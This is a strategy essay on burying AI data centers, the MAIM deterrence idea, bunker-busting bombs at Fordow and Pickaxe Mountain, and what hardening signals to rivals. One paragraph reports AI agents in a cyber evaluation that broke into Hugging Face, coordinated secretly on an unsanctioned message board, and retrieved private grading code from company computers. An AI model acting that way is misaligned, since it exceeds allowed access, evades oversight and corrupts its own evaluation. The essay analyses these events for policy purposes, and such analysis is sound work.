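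Conflicting assessments appeared within days. President Trump wrote that "obliteration is an accurate term", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump says U.S. will bomb Pickaxe Mountain* (2026), which covers his threat a year later against Iran's remaining site. A classified assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, found that the attacks did limited damage to Fordow's advanced centrifuges and delayed the program by "a few months" at most. The White House press secretary replied that 14 such bombs on their targets meant "total obliteration". Trump then called the intelligence "very inconclusive". In July the Pentagon estimated that the attacks had set the program back by one to two years.

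Part of the dispute was over what to measure. Destroying a plant delays a nuclear weapon only if the owner has no other plant, and Iran still had its enriched uranium and may have had spare centrifuges. Grossi said days after the attack that Fordow's centrifuges were no longer working, because they cannot tolerate strong vibration. Vibration could have stopped them even if no bomb had entered the hall. Without inspections, nobody outside Iran could tell how much of the plant was intact. The attack is good evidence that bombing can stop a deeply buried plant, but it does little to show that the GBU-57 can break through 80 meters of rock.

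### Pickaxe Mountain and the next bomb

Pickaxe Mountain has two separate tunnel networks, one built around 2007 and a larger one begun in 2020. The newer network has two entrances on the west side and two on the east. Pappas (2026), in *Ancient geology could insulate Iran's nuclear centrifuges from bombing*, traces the mountain's hard rock to a volcanic arc that formed tens of millions of years ago.

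Some analysts estimate that the halls are 80 to 100 meters deep, based on how much rock Iran has removed. CSIS disputes this method. A kilometer of tunnel produces the same amount of rubble whether it runs level, upward or downward, so the rubble indicates the tunnels' volume rather than their depth. The halls could be shallower than estimated or considerably deeper.

The evidence for the visible defenses is stronger. The tunnels bend behind their entrances, so a missile cannot fly straight in and a blast would lose much of its force before reaching the halls. After the 2026 war began, Iran also dumped earth at the eastern entrances, enough to hinder vehicles but not to close the tunnels.

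Analysts disagree about how Iran reacted to the 2025 strikes. CSIS compared images from June and September 2025 and concluded that Iran had stepped up construction. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2025), in *Update on Iran’s Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, looked at the same months and saw late-stage work continuing as it had before the war, with neither expansion nor acceleration. The 2026 surge is clearer, but by then Iran was fitting out the interior, which would have increased traffic anyway.

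Press TV's *US-Israeli war machine cannot destroy Iran’s Pickaxe Mountain* (2026) said that available weapons could not reach the site. Iranian state media would want Washington to believe this whether or not it was true. Gulf News' *Verification gaps and hardened sites complicate US response to Iran’s nuclear moves*, however, relays a CNN report that it is unclear whether existing weapons could reach deep enough.

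To address the problem, the US Air Force awarded a prototype contract for a successor bomb in September 2025 and named the bomb the GBU-76/B in June 2026, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Next-Generation Penetrator*. Prototype work should continue through September 2028.

The Pentagon has been preparing tests in rock like Iran's. On February 27, 2026, the day before the war began, it announced an urgent contract for work on a test tunnel at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The contract papers mention a live-fire test of "classified capabilities against rapidly emerging threats". TWZ's *Work At Underground Test Site A New Indicator Of Possible Strikes* reports that CNN's sources connected the test to Iran's deepest sites, but CNN could not confirm that it had taken place. The range has tested weapons in granite since the 1990s. By 2015, testing had fractured so much of the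 rock at the first site that the Army was planning a new one.

### Why destruction is the wrong test

An underground plant needs people, electricity, air and equipment from outside, so an attacker who cannot destroy it may still be able to stop its work by cutting off one of them. In June 2025, before the United States joined the attack, Israeli strikes cut the power to the underground halls at Natanz. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought the sudden power loss had probably ruined centrifuges that the bombs had not hit. A power failure had also damaged the plant in 2021.

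Soldiers can also raid a buried site. In September 2024 Israeli soldiers destroyed an underground missile factory in Syria in one night, after gathering a great deal of intelligence about it. Owners can make such raids harder by filling the entrances with earth, as Iran did at Fordow before the bombing. But this also keeps out the owner's trucks and workers, so it suits a store of uranium much better than a factory.

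An attacker can keep a buried site closed by repeatedly collapsing its entrances. According to Trevithick, the United States is watching the collapsed tunnels at Isfahan, where much of Iran's enriched uranium is probably buried, and is ready to strike anyone who tries to reopen them. If an owner needs eight weeks to clear an entrance and the attacker needs two weeks to notice and collapse it again, the site is usable for two weeks in every ten. Equipment inside may also deteriorate if nobody can maintain it.

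Repeated strikes keep the site closed only as long as the attacker is able and willing to continue them. If the attacker in this example loses interest or has to send its aircraft elsewhere, the site reopens in eight weeks. The attacker can also run out of bombs. The United States had about 20 GBU-57s before June 2025, by one published estimate, and used 14 in one night. CSIS considers bombing Iran every few months unsustainable.

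Burying a facility slows an attack but does not make it immune. The attacker has to strike repeatedly instead of once, which gives the owner time to repair the damage and outsiders time to object or mediate.

### Whether this is an action-reaction spiral

In an action-reaction spiral, each side acts mainly in response to the other's last move and prompts the next one. McNamara used similar language about missile defenses in 1967. Alternating moves are weak evidence of a spiral, because two governments pursuing unrelated plans would also appear to take turns. A more useful test is whether one side would have stopped if the other had.

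| Step | What it responded to | Other reasons for it |
|---|---|---|
| GBU-28 (1991) | Iraqi bunkers that had withstood lighter bombs | None of importance |
| Tarhuna (1990s) | American threats in the late 1980s against Rabta, an above-ground Libyan plant | Secrecy |
| B61-11 (1997) | Deep bunkers, especially in Russia | Retiring an old nine-megaton bomb |
| GBU-57 (from about 2004) | Buried sites in several countries | North Korea's many tunnels |
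| Fordow (by 2007) | Threats to attack Natanz | Secrecy |
| Pickaxe Mountain's newer tunnels (2020) | Sabotage at Natanz | Replacing a wrecked workshop |
| GBU-76/B (2020s) | Sites too deep for the GBU-57 | Replacing scarce bombs |

Only the GBU-28 was clearly developed in response to a particular set of bunkers. Work on the GBU-57 began before Iran had centrifuges at Fordow, and years before Western governments revealed the site in 2009. Later work on the bomb was more closely tied to specific targets. Trevithick writes that the Americans developed it at least partly to threaten Iran's underground sites, and the 15 years of work Caine described were largely spent studying Fordow.

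Iran dug in response to threats of attack, but not especially to American bombs. It told the IAEA in 2009 that it had built Fordow as a backup because of growing threats to Natanz. It had kept the plant secret until Western intelligence found it, so concealment may have mattered as much as protection. According to PBS's *What to know about Iran's Pickaxe Mountain*, Iran started the newer tunnels there because of repeated sabotage at Natanz, rather than bombing. Trevithick calls the construction at Pickaxe Mountain a clear response to American threats, but that may explain the tunnels' depth better than the decision to dig them.

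The history up to about 2020 is better described as two programs that influenced each other than as a spiral, because each side also had other reasons to act. Israeli bombs and saboteurs could reach Iran's centrifuges on the surface, so Iran had good reason to bury them even without the American GBU-57. The U.S. Air Force would still have wanted a bomb to use against North Korea if Iran had never dug Fordow.

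Since then the two sides have responded to each other more directly. PBS correspondent Sebastian Walker raised the possibility that the 2025 strikes pushed Iran's program further underground, and the Pentagon is now preparing to test weapons in granite. The GBU-76/B fits this pattern less well, because the Air Force was asking industry about a successor to the GBU-57 in 2024, before it had dropped one in combat.

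An American promise to stop building penetrating bombs would probably not have stopped Iran from digging while Israel remained a threat. AI projects may also face several possible attackers. The United Arab Emirates is considering mountain sites because of Iranian drones and missiles, and an agreement between the United States and China would not remove that threat.

### Where AI clusters differ

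Centrifuges are unusually easy to bury. Fordow holds about 3,000 of them in about 54,000 square feet, and such a plant runs on a few megawatts at most. Crusoe's planned AI data center campus at Abilene has about 75 times the floor space and needs hundreds of times the power. The buried Soviet reactors gave off as much heat as the campus would, but they depended on an exposed river for cooling.

A cluster of that size could not run for long if its connections to the surface were cut. Generating one gigawatt from stored diesel would burn roughly 6 million liters a day, about 200 tanker trucks' worth. Cooling the chips from an underground reservoir would take about half a million cubic meters of water a day, even if the water warmed by 40 degrees Celsius. A nuclear reactor inside the mountain would eliminate the need for diesel but add more heat. Reactors turn only about a third of their heat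 into electricity, so the owner would have to remove about three gigawatts of heat instead of one.

Protecting a hall with more rock is cheap, but extra power lines and cooling plants are expensive and may also be exposed to attack. The National Academies' conclusion about digging does not apply to this equipment. A second gigawatt of backup power costs about as much as the first, and an attacker may be able to disable both in similar ways.

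Interrupting these systems would do less lasting damage to an AI project than to an enrichment plant. A centrifuge can break if it loses power at high speed. Chips usually just stop, and a training run can resume from its last saved copy. A rival could therefore hope to pause a project for weeks, which is less drastic than bombing the chips. People nearby might not see it that way, though, if the same power plant also supplied a city.

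A race between deeper clusters and bigger bombs seems unlikely. The B-2s that bombed Fordow faced air defenses that Israel had already badly damaged. Neither the United States nor China could expect to fly heavy bombers over the other's territory so freely, and China has no known equivalent of the GBU-57 and the B-2. The GBU-57 also took about seven years from the first contract to delivery, which is longer than a frontier cluster stays at the frontier. A state that feared a buried cluster would have more reason to try to compromise the cluster's networks, staff or power supply than to build a bigger bomb.

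Smaller clusters could change this. If better algorithms let a leading project train on 20 megawatts, it would need about half a cubic meter of cooling water per second instead of 24, and its chips might fit in a hall no bigger than Fordow's. Backup power would become affordable, and the digger would regain much of its advantage. Even today, an owner could easily bury copies of its model weights and a small cluster to run them, though the machines that trained the model would remain exposed.

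## When sabotage stops working and only threats of war remain

A state that cannot bomb a buried cluster will probably try to sabotage it through its networks, staff or power supply, but the owner can protect those too. Each successful defense removes an option from the rival's escalation ladder, and the mildest options are usually the easiest to remove.

### What hardening removes from the ladder

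Good cyber defenses and careful staff vetting block spying and covert sabotage, which the attacker can deny and the victim can choose to overlook. Underground data centers and air defenses block a limited strike on the chips. But hardening an AI project doesn't protect its owner's ports, banks, cities or navy, so a rival can still threaten those.

| Rival's option | Hardening that would remove it | Harm outside the project |
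|---|---|---|
| Spying and covert sabotage | Cyber and personnel | Little |
| Open cyberattack on the project | Cyber | Little |
| Strike on the cluster | Burial and air defense | Some deaths near the site |
| Strike on shared power or cooling | Separate, protected supplies, which are expensive | Blackouts and water shortages |
| Sanctions and export controls | None | Economic losses |
| Attacks on cities, the economy or armed forces | None | War |

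The options that remain after hardening hurt more people. Delaney also warns that AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power that an attack on it could look more escalatory than the attacker intended.

A hardened project's rival still has some options short of war. Delaney mentions sanctions, export controls and proxy wars as ways to apply pressure without targeting AI. The rival could also hack other parts of the economy. American agencies have found a Chinese state group they call Volt Typhoon inside the networks of U.S. utilities, and *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that China may therefore already have a crude way to disable valuable American assets. But sanctions work slowly, and an attack on utilities would hurt civilians and might not stop the AI cluster, which could have its own generators.

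### The case against sabotage-proof projects

In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect large, perhaps state-backed projects to have much better security than today's companies. Such projects could use many AI systems to fix software flaws, and AI-driven surveillance could make covert sabotage much harder. If these defenses succeeded, MAIM would depend entirely on the threat of missiles, which they call "dangerously unstable".

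In one example, a government wrongly concludes that its rival is training its most advanced system in a particular data center, perhaps because the rival has started hiding its work. To keep its threat believable, the government considers firing missiles at the building. Acting on this mistake with missiles could start a nuclear war, whereas sabotaging the computers, had that still been possible, might only have set back unimportant work by a few weeks.

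Sabotage can stop working even against imperfect defenses. A state with mediocre hackers may run out of covert options while a more capable one still has several. Sabotage may also succeed but do too little damage to matter. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that even leading cyber powers have seldom managed severe, targeted damage in wartime. This somewhat weakens their case against hardening. If hackers could never do much damage to a well-run project, better security removes few of a rival's options, and the dangerous reliance on missiles already exists.

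Missiles are a particularly bad substitute for sabotage between the United States and China. China built its intercontinental missiles to carry nuclear warheads, so American officers who saw one coming could not assume that it carried an ordinary explosive or was aimed at a data center. If the cluster is also too deep for conventional missiles, Delaney's list of acts that might delay American AI includes worse options, such as tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure and nuclear explosions high above the country, whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck power grids and electronics over a huge area. He thinks China is far less likely to do these things than to launch cyberattacks, but the best security would prevent cyberattacks.

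For this reason, Delaney advises supporters of MAIM to oppose level 5 cybersecurity, the highest level. He wants rivals to be able to see into a project as well as disrupt it. Visibility may be more valuable, because a government that can read a project's internal messages might learn that there is nothing to attack.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang place threats against non-AI assets at the top of their escalation ladder, as a fallback that states would seldom need. A rival facing a sabotage-proof project would need it almost from the start. The threat to sabotage a cluster is easy to believe because the attacker would directly remove the thing it fears and lose little itself. If it bombed a port instead, the cluster would keep running, and the attacker would have to hope that the owner switched it off to end the bombing. MAIM would then shift from deterrence by denial to deterrence by punishment,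 as Abecassis expects, and the threat would depend on the owner believing that its rival would accept a war.

### Whether anyone would believe the larger threat

In the 1950s the United States tried to deter small attacks by threatening nuclear war. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles announced in January 1954 that the country would depend mainly on "a great capacity to retaliate, instantly". The policy, later called massive retaliation, was attractive because bombers with nuclear weapons cost less than armies large enough to match the communist countries everywhere. William Kaufmann, a political scientist at Princeton, objected that year that Soviet leaders would not believe the United States would start a nuclear war over a minor attack, especially as their ability to hit back grew.

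American threats of nuclear war had a mixed record in the 1950s. The besieged French garrison at Dien Bien Phu, in Vietnam, surrendered in May 1954 without any American intervention. The following spring, President Eisenhower hinted that he might use nuclear weapons to defend small islands off the Chinese coast, and China stopped shelling them, though historians disagree about how much the hints contributed. By 1961 President Kennedy wanted "a wider choice than humiliation or all-out nuclear action", and his government paid for larger conventional forces to get it. Making an AI project sabotage-proof narrows a rival's options, pushing it toward the choice between humiliation and war that Kennedy was trying to escape.

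Schelling offered a partial solution in *The Strategy of Conflict*, in a chapter on "the threat that leaves something to chance". A government that would never start a war on purpose can still do things that might lead to one, such as putting its forces on alert or blockading a port. Ships collide, officers misread orders, and leaders lose control of events. The government only has to convince its opponent that the crisis might get out of hand.

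Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival would lose 100 if a dangerous project succeeded, as in the closing-window model, and that each side would lose 500 in a war. The rival cannot believably threaten to start the war deliberately, because it would be giving up 500 to save 100. But if it expects the owner to give in, it gains by creating any crisis in which the chance of war is below 20%. Suppose also that the owner would lose 60 by stopping the project. The owner should then give in once the risk of war passes 12%, because 0.12 × 500 = 60. The threat therefore works when the risk is between 12% and 20%.

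If the owner values the project at 150 instead, it will accept a risk of up to 30%, and the rival has to back down first. Neither side knows the other's numbers, and both have reason to exaggerate their own. The worst case is that each expects the other to give way a little later.

This example assumes that the rival is certain the project is dangerous. A rival that puts the chance at only 30% expects to lose 30 and will accept no more than a 6% risk of war, too little to make the owner back down. To outlast an owner that values the project at 60, it would have to be more than 60% sure. Covert sabotage in the earlier model had a 30% chance of working and meant a loss of 2 for the attacker, so it was worth attempting for a rival only 7% sure. Closing off sabotage therefore prevents many attacks by mildly suspicious governments, but it leaves very frightened ones with only dangerous ways to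 act.

Hardening's effect on the overall risk of war depends on how many confrontations it prevents. Ten acts of sabotage that each have a 1% chance of leading to war carry a combined risk of nearly 10%. One standoff over a hardened project, with the 12% chance of war needed to make the owner give in, is about as dangerous. An owner whose defenses replaced ten acts of sabotage with one standoff would therefore be no safer, but it would be much safer if those defenses prevented all ten and no standoff followed.

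### When the threat would deter, fail or lead to war

A threat of war is most likely to deter when the rival plainly has more at stake than the project's owner, and when the owner gets something for stopping. Schelling's work explains the second condition, and *Demonstrating Restraint* applies it to AI. A state has to convince its opponent both that it will do harm if the opponent defects and that it will hold back if the opponent cooperates. An American government that expected China to attack its power grid whether or not it shut down its AI project would have no reason to shut it down.

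*Demonstrating Restraint* discusses a speculative way to make the penalty for breaking a promise believable without threatening war. A state would fit some of its valuable assets with a mechanism that automatically degrades them if credible evidence shows that it has broken its word. In the toy example, the mechanism is a kill switch on the power supply of crucial military data centers. The obvious way to cheat is to build new AI systems without the mechanism, so the discovery of such systems would also trigger the penalty. The mechanism would give rivals of a hardened project a response well short of bombing. However, someone would still have to discover the cheating, and the strong security that hinders sabotage also makes that harder.

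An owner might not believe the threat for several reasons. Delaney points out that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little. Nikita Khrushchev similarly damaged his credibility when he gave the Western powers six months to leave West Berlin in November 1958, then let the deadline pass. The United States could also use what Delaney calls "salami-slicing", adding chips and lengthening training runs so gradually that no single increase seemed worth a war. This works especially well against large threats, because a rival can answer a small step with a small act of sabotage but hardly with a bombing campaign.

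A threat can deter even when its red line is vague. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but as Delaney notes, Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew that no one would ever fire. This example supports modest threats more than large ones. Shooting down one aircraft is a believable response to a serious intrusion, and a NATO government can do it without expecting to lose its own cities.

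A threat is dangerous if the rival means it but the project's owner doesn't believe it. A rival can use small attacks to prove it is serious, and Delaney thinks China could show its resolve by escalating gradually. If the project's defenses defeat every small attack, China loses much of this ability. A failed attack still gives some evidence of resolve, but only if the owner notices it and blames the right country. Even then, the owner may just conclude that its defenses are working. The first act that convinces the owner could then be a missile strike.

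War is also more likely if the two governments disagree about what AI can do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that MAIM works only if leaders already believe in it. If American officials saw a training run as ordinary business, they might dismiss China's threat to fight over it as absurd and continue the run. Delaney thinks attacks on AI infrastructure in the United States would also seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

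### What weak security invites

Owners can reasonably answer that they cannot leave their systems open to one careful foreign government and still keep everyone else out. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report whose findings covered the most expensive new data centers in the United States. The report's writers said it had circulated inside the Trump White House. A state that steals a model may catch up, which could make it less afraid of the leader. But it also then has a powerful system that it may not be able to control and that others may steal in turn.

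Attackers who don't care about the balance of power can use the same weaknesses. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) cites a survey in which 61% of professionals named physical security as a leading threat to American data centers, up from 40% in 2024. After the United States attacked Iran in February 2026, the security company Palo Alto Networks reported that more than 60 Iran-aligned hacking groups had mobilized. If one of them crippled an American training run during a dispute over Taiwan, officials in Washington might well suspect China first.

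This is a decisive argument against leaving projects at their present level of security. It is weaker against Delaney's advice, because he objects only to level 5. A project at level 4 should stop nearly all criminals and most governments, while the best intelligence services might still get in. But security is hard to set that precisely. If Chinese hackers can find a flaw, somebody else may find it next month, particularly by using AI to search. An owner that knowingly left such a flaw open would also be gambling that the intruder would only watch or delay the project, rather than tamper with a model that the armed forces were about to use.

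The owner can also make its own responses milder. *AI Security Priorities* proposes a strategy of sanctions and diplomatic consequences for theft and sabotage. A detailed, mostly classified plan would guide officials, and a short public statement would be deliberately less specific. Such penalties will not frighten a government that fears for its survival, but they would let the United States respond to a theft without having to choose between a military strike and silence.

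### How close projects are to resisting sabotage

In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote that AI companies were generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 on the five-level scale, and that quick fixes over a few months were very unlikely to bring them to level 4 or 5. Events in 2026 suggest that the companies are still far from those levels. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. According to OpenAI, five agents also ran commands on the company's own research computers and retrieved private grading code.

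The intruders in that case were OpenAI's own systems, which started from the inside, so the episode does not show how well the company would resist a foreign intelligence service. But its internal barriers failed, and a well-placed spy or a hacker with stolen credentials would also start from the inside.

AI that finds and exploits software flaws could help either side. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because of a leap in its hacking ability, giving it to selected organizations to secure their own software. Epoch AI's June review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less clear improvement in finding them. Defenders who get such a model first can repair their systems before attackers have anything comparable. They may also close a foreign intelligence service's hidden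 way in without learning that it existed. The service would notice that it had lost access and might wonder what the defenders were preparing to do.

Formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program has some property, could eventually make software much harder to sabotage. It used to be so slow that experts spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs. Each proof covers only the property it states, such as that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size. Such proofs cannot detect a bribed administrator or a chip altered at the factory, and a training cluster runs far more software than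 these libraries contain.

Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, writes that states have nearly always used cyber weapons tactically and have rarely achieved broad, lasting effects. They have struggled to predict what an operation will do, to work within complicated secrecy rules, and to assemble enough experts. AI agents could clearly ease the shortage of experts, but they may be less help in predicting the effects of an attack on a secret and unfamiliar system such as a well-guarded AI project.

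Software defenses will probably improve faster than defenses against insiders and tampered equipment. If so, the strongest intelligence services will keep some covert ways to sabotage AI projects for years, and weaker services will lose theirs first. The first government left with only threats of war may therefore be one that has missiles but a mediocre intelligence service, rather than China or the United States.

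### The CNAS proposal and its reception

American analysts have begun to discuss intervening against a Chinese project. Jacob Stokes's CNAS report *Superpowers and AGI*, published on August 27, 2026, recommends in its summary that the United States "conduct a scenario exercise" to test when and how it might stop China from developing AGI. The summary also recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first, and putting AGI on the agenda of talks with Beijing, but it does not mention bombing.

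*Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the full report as suggesting that a state behind in AGI could sabotage the leader's systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Stokes also reportedly wrote that conventional weapons could destroy data centers. According to the South China Morning Post, the report called for considering diplomatic, espionage, cyber and military measures, including strikes before China had AGI, and for weighing the risk that they would lead to general war.

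A week later, at an online event on September 3, Stokes said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions, according to 华侨网's *鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), which cites the same newspaper. He was proposing that they prepare for a decision. The Star kept the word "consider" in its headline, *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026), but a week after the event Collins (2026) presented the idea as an instruction in the headline *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*.

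The reaction was mostly hostile. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, said striking data centers over what they might be used for would be "the height of recklessness". The commentary on 华侨网 acknowledged that a think tank's report is not American policy, but argued that discussing such strikes openly increases hostility. An AI expert cited in the headline of 看看新闻全球眼's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026) said the United States was talking this way because it was getting anxious. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an automatically written entry in an incident database, recorded the proposal as a possible hazard and noted that nothing had happened.

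Most writing on MAIM has China threatening an American project, but Stokes considers the reverse, in which the United States falls behind and has to decide what to do. He reportedly thinks a cyberattack might not bring large-scale retaliation, which makes it an attractive first choice but also gives Chinese officials who read about the proposal another reason to secure their networks. If they succeeded, an American president who wanted to stop the Chinese project by force would be left with the options that Stokes thought could lead to general war. A scenario exercise that included a sabotage-proof Chinese cluster would show officials that problem years before they might face it. Talks would still be possible however well China protected its computers, and in May President Trump and President Xi told their representatives to set up a channel for discussing AI.

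## What deep burial tells a rival about intentions

A buried AI project would alarm rival governments much less if they were sure its owner only wanted to keep it safe. They can photograph the tunnels but can't observe the owner's plans, so they may treat the tunnels as evidence of the plans. Ehud Barak, for example, took Iran's better protection as a sign that it was waiting to build a bomb. How much burial reveals depends on which kinds of states do it, and how often.

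### When an expensive action is informative

A state will deny planning breakout, a rapid move to a decisive capability before rivals can stop it, whether or not it is planning one, so rivals learn nothing from the denial. A costly signal is an action that reveals intent because an actor without that intent would seldom accept the losses it brings. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) describes how a resolved person can stand apart from an unresolved one by sending a signal that the unresolved person would find too costly.

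Deep burial is evidence that a state plans breakout only if states planning breakout pay for it much more often than others do. The expense alone does not show intent. Hospitals spend a lot on backup generators, and nobody concludes that they are planning to cut off the city's power. Similarly, a rival could learn nothing about intentions from a $200 billion cavern if peaceful states dug them as often as states planning breakout.

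Most of the theory is about governments that want others to believe them. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes between tying hands, such as by making a public threat that would embarrass a leader if she backed down, and sinking costs, such as by mobilizing troops. Quek adds "installment costs", which a state commits to incurring later, and "reducible costs", which it incurs now but can recover if it does what it said it would.

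Burial combines several kinds of signaling cost. The excavation is a sunk cost, and the extra cooling is an installment cost. The whole expense might also be reducible for a state planning breakout, since dominance would repay it many times over, while a state that only wanted to be safe would never recover the money. This is a good theoretical reason to expect aggressive states to dig more often. However, a state planning breakout would usually prefer that nobody noticed its cavern, so burial is closer to evidence that a rival discovers than to a signal sent on purpose.

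### Whether states planning breakout would dig more often

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang estimate that burying a leading AI project could push its total cost to several hundred billion dollars. A company that only wants to sell chatbots has little reason to spend that much on burial, while a government that expects its rivals to attack because of what it is about to do has a much better one. Hendrycks and his coauthors add that rumors of hardening could be enough to make rivals fear that a state is about to gamble with everyone's security.

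Hendrycks and Khoja expect hardening to provide "ample confirmation" of belligerent intentions when it is combined with a refusal of transparency and talks, despite a series of smaller interventions. They do not claim that burial alone would be enough.

If hardening slows a project down as much as some claim, the state in the greatest hurry has the most reason not to bury its project. It might build above ground and hope to finish before anyone reacts. A patient government that mainly feared war could accept the delay more easily. No state is known to have buried a frontier cluster, so there is no record of which kind of government does so more often.

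### The inference in numbers

Suppose there are 1,000 AI projects, and 100 of them (10%) belong to states planning breakout. If those states bury 60% of their projects and other states bury 10% of theirs, there will be 60 buried projects in the first group and 90 in the second. A rival that sees a buried project and knows nothing else about it should put the chance that its owner plans breakout at 60 out of 150, or 40%.

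Now suppose that rivals have been threatening to sabotage or bomb AI projects, and that this leads half of the peaceful owners to bury theirs. There are then 450 peaceful buried projects alongside the 60 dangerous ones, so the chance that a buried project is dangerous is 60 out of 510, or about 12%. The rival learns almost nothing from seeing that a project is buried, because the threats gave every owner a reason to bury.

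The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions. The starting chance is 10% in every row.

| Situation | States planning breakout that bury | Others that bury | Chance of breakout intent if buried | Chance if exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threats | 60% | 10% | 40% | 5% |
| Threats frighten peaceful owners | 60% | 50% | 12% | 8% |
| Threats frighten everyone | 90% | 50% | 17% | 2% |
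| Burial is a national habit | 90% | 80% | 11% | 5% |
| Racing states are in too much of a hurry to dig | 5% | 10% | 5% | 10% |

These differences could decide whether a rival attacks. In the closing-window model, a rival that thinks a project is less than 25% likely to be dangerous never strikes without first learning more about it. If the dangerous projects are those whose owners plan breakout, burial raises the estimated chance of danger from 10% to 40% for a rival that has made no threats. The estimate should stay below 25% for a rival whose threats have frightened peaceful owners into burying their projects.

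Threatening a project therefore makes its hardening less informative about a state's intentions. This is a problem for MAIM, which depends on every state knowing that its rivals are ready to sabotage a bid for dominance. As that threat becomes better known, more of the peaceful states will protect themselves against it, making the dangerous ones harder to identify.

Hendrycks and Khoja could answer that refusing inspections would help distinguish the states planning breakout from the others. Suppose the rival asks to inspect all 510 projects buried under threat, and 80% of the states planning breakout refuse, along with 20% of the others. Then 48 of the 138 refusals come from states planning breakout, so a refusal raises the chance that a project's owner is planning breakout from 12% to 35%. But peaceful owners may worry that inspectors would help plan an attack. If half of them refuse for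 that reason, a refusal raises the chance only to 18%.

In Hendrycks and Khoja's scenario, the smaller interventions could include sabotage that has already happened. An innocent owner would then have especially good reasons to build underground and distrust inspectors, so "ample confirmation" seems too strong. The owner would have less excuse to refuse an inspection that revealed nothing useful to an attacker. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that an AI system could inspect a facility and report only whether anyone there was creating destabilizing models, though they call the idea speculative.

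What a rival concludes from burial depends as much on its starting estimate as on the tunnels. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They contrast this with the United States, where a congressional commission proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI in 2024 and President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A Chinese analyst might reasonably start at 30% for an American project. Burial would raise that to 72% without threats and 34% with them. Both exceed the level at which a blind strike becomes worthwhile, so American statements could make a buried American project look more dangerous than a buried Chinese one.

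### Fordow

The leaders of the United States, France and Britain made this kind of inference in public on September 25, 2009, when they revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom. President Obama said that its "size and configuration" were inconsistent with a peaceful program, according to the White House's *Obama, Sarkozy, and Brown on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009). Four days earlier, Iran had sent the IAEA a vague letter about a new pilot plant. American officials believed Iran sent it because it had learned that the plant was no longer secret.

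The officials said in the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009) that the plant had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, too few to make commercial sense but "the right size" for a bomb or two a year. The U.S. government's *Q&A on the Qom Enrichment Facility* put the plant's capacity at about one weapon's worth a year and noted that Iran had designed Natanz for 54,000 centrifuges to fuel a single power reactor.

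Secrecy was the second part of the argument. Inspectors regularly visited Natanz and would have noticed if Iran made weapons-grade uranium there. If Iran expelled them, everyone would assume it was building a bomb. A secret second plant was therefore the obvious way to build one, and Western intelligence services had been looking for such a plant. The officials also described the site as heavily protected and disguised. It was on a military base, although the Americans believed Iran's civilian nuclear agency ran it.

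Iran replied in a letter of October 28, quoted in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009), that growing military threats had led it to create "contingency centers" for various organizations. It said its nuclear agency had asked for one as a backup for Natanz. By its account, it received the Fordow site in the second half of 2007 and started building the plant then.

The size of the plant fits this explanation better than American officials acknowledged. Only 3,936 centrifuges were enriching uranium at Natanz when the IAEA checked in early November 2009. With 3,000 machines, Fordow could have replaced about three-quarters of them, so it was a plausible backup for Natanz as it was then operating, though not for the full plant Iran had designed. A plant of Fordow's size was suitable for either purpose.

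The secrecy is harder to explain as protection. Rock is supposed to protect a plant even when an attacker knows where it is, but a plant meant to produce bomb material unnoticed has to stay hidden. Iranian officials may have doubted that the rock would protect the plant. But the IAEA found that even if Iran's dates were correct, Iran had broken its obligation to report the plant.

Those dates were doubtful. Satellite images showed construction at the site between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006, and several governments told the IAEA that design work had begun in 2006. Common Dreams (2009) defended Iran by linking its decision to a campaign of American threats, including December 2006 reports that a second aircraft carrier group was going to the Persian Gulf. Work had resumed before those reports, though the American press had been discussing a possible attack since that spring. New Paradigms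 Forum's *More Iranian Safeguards Violations* dismissed the fear of attack as a "disingenuous" excuse for years of concealment.

American intelligence agencies drew a more limited conclusion than the politicians did. The Q&A stated that they still believed Iran had stopped its nuclear weapons program in 2003, and that the discovery did not by itself contradict this. Iran could want the option of making a bomb without having decided to make one.

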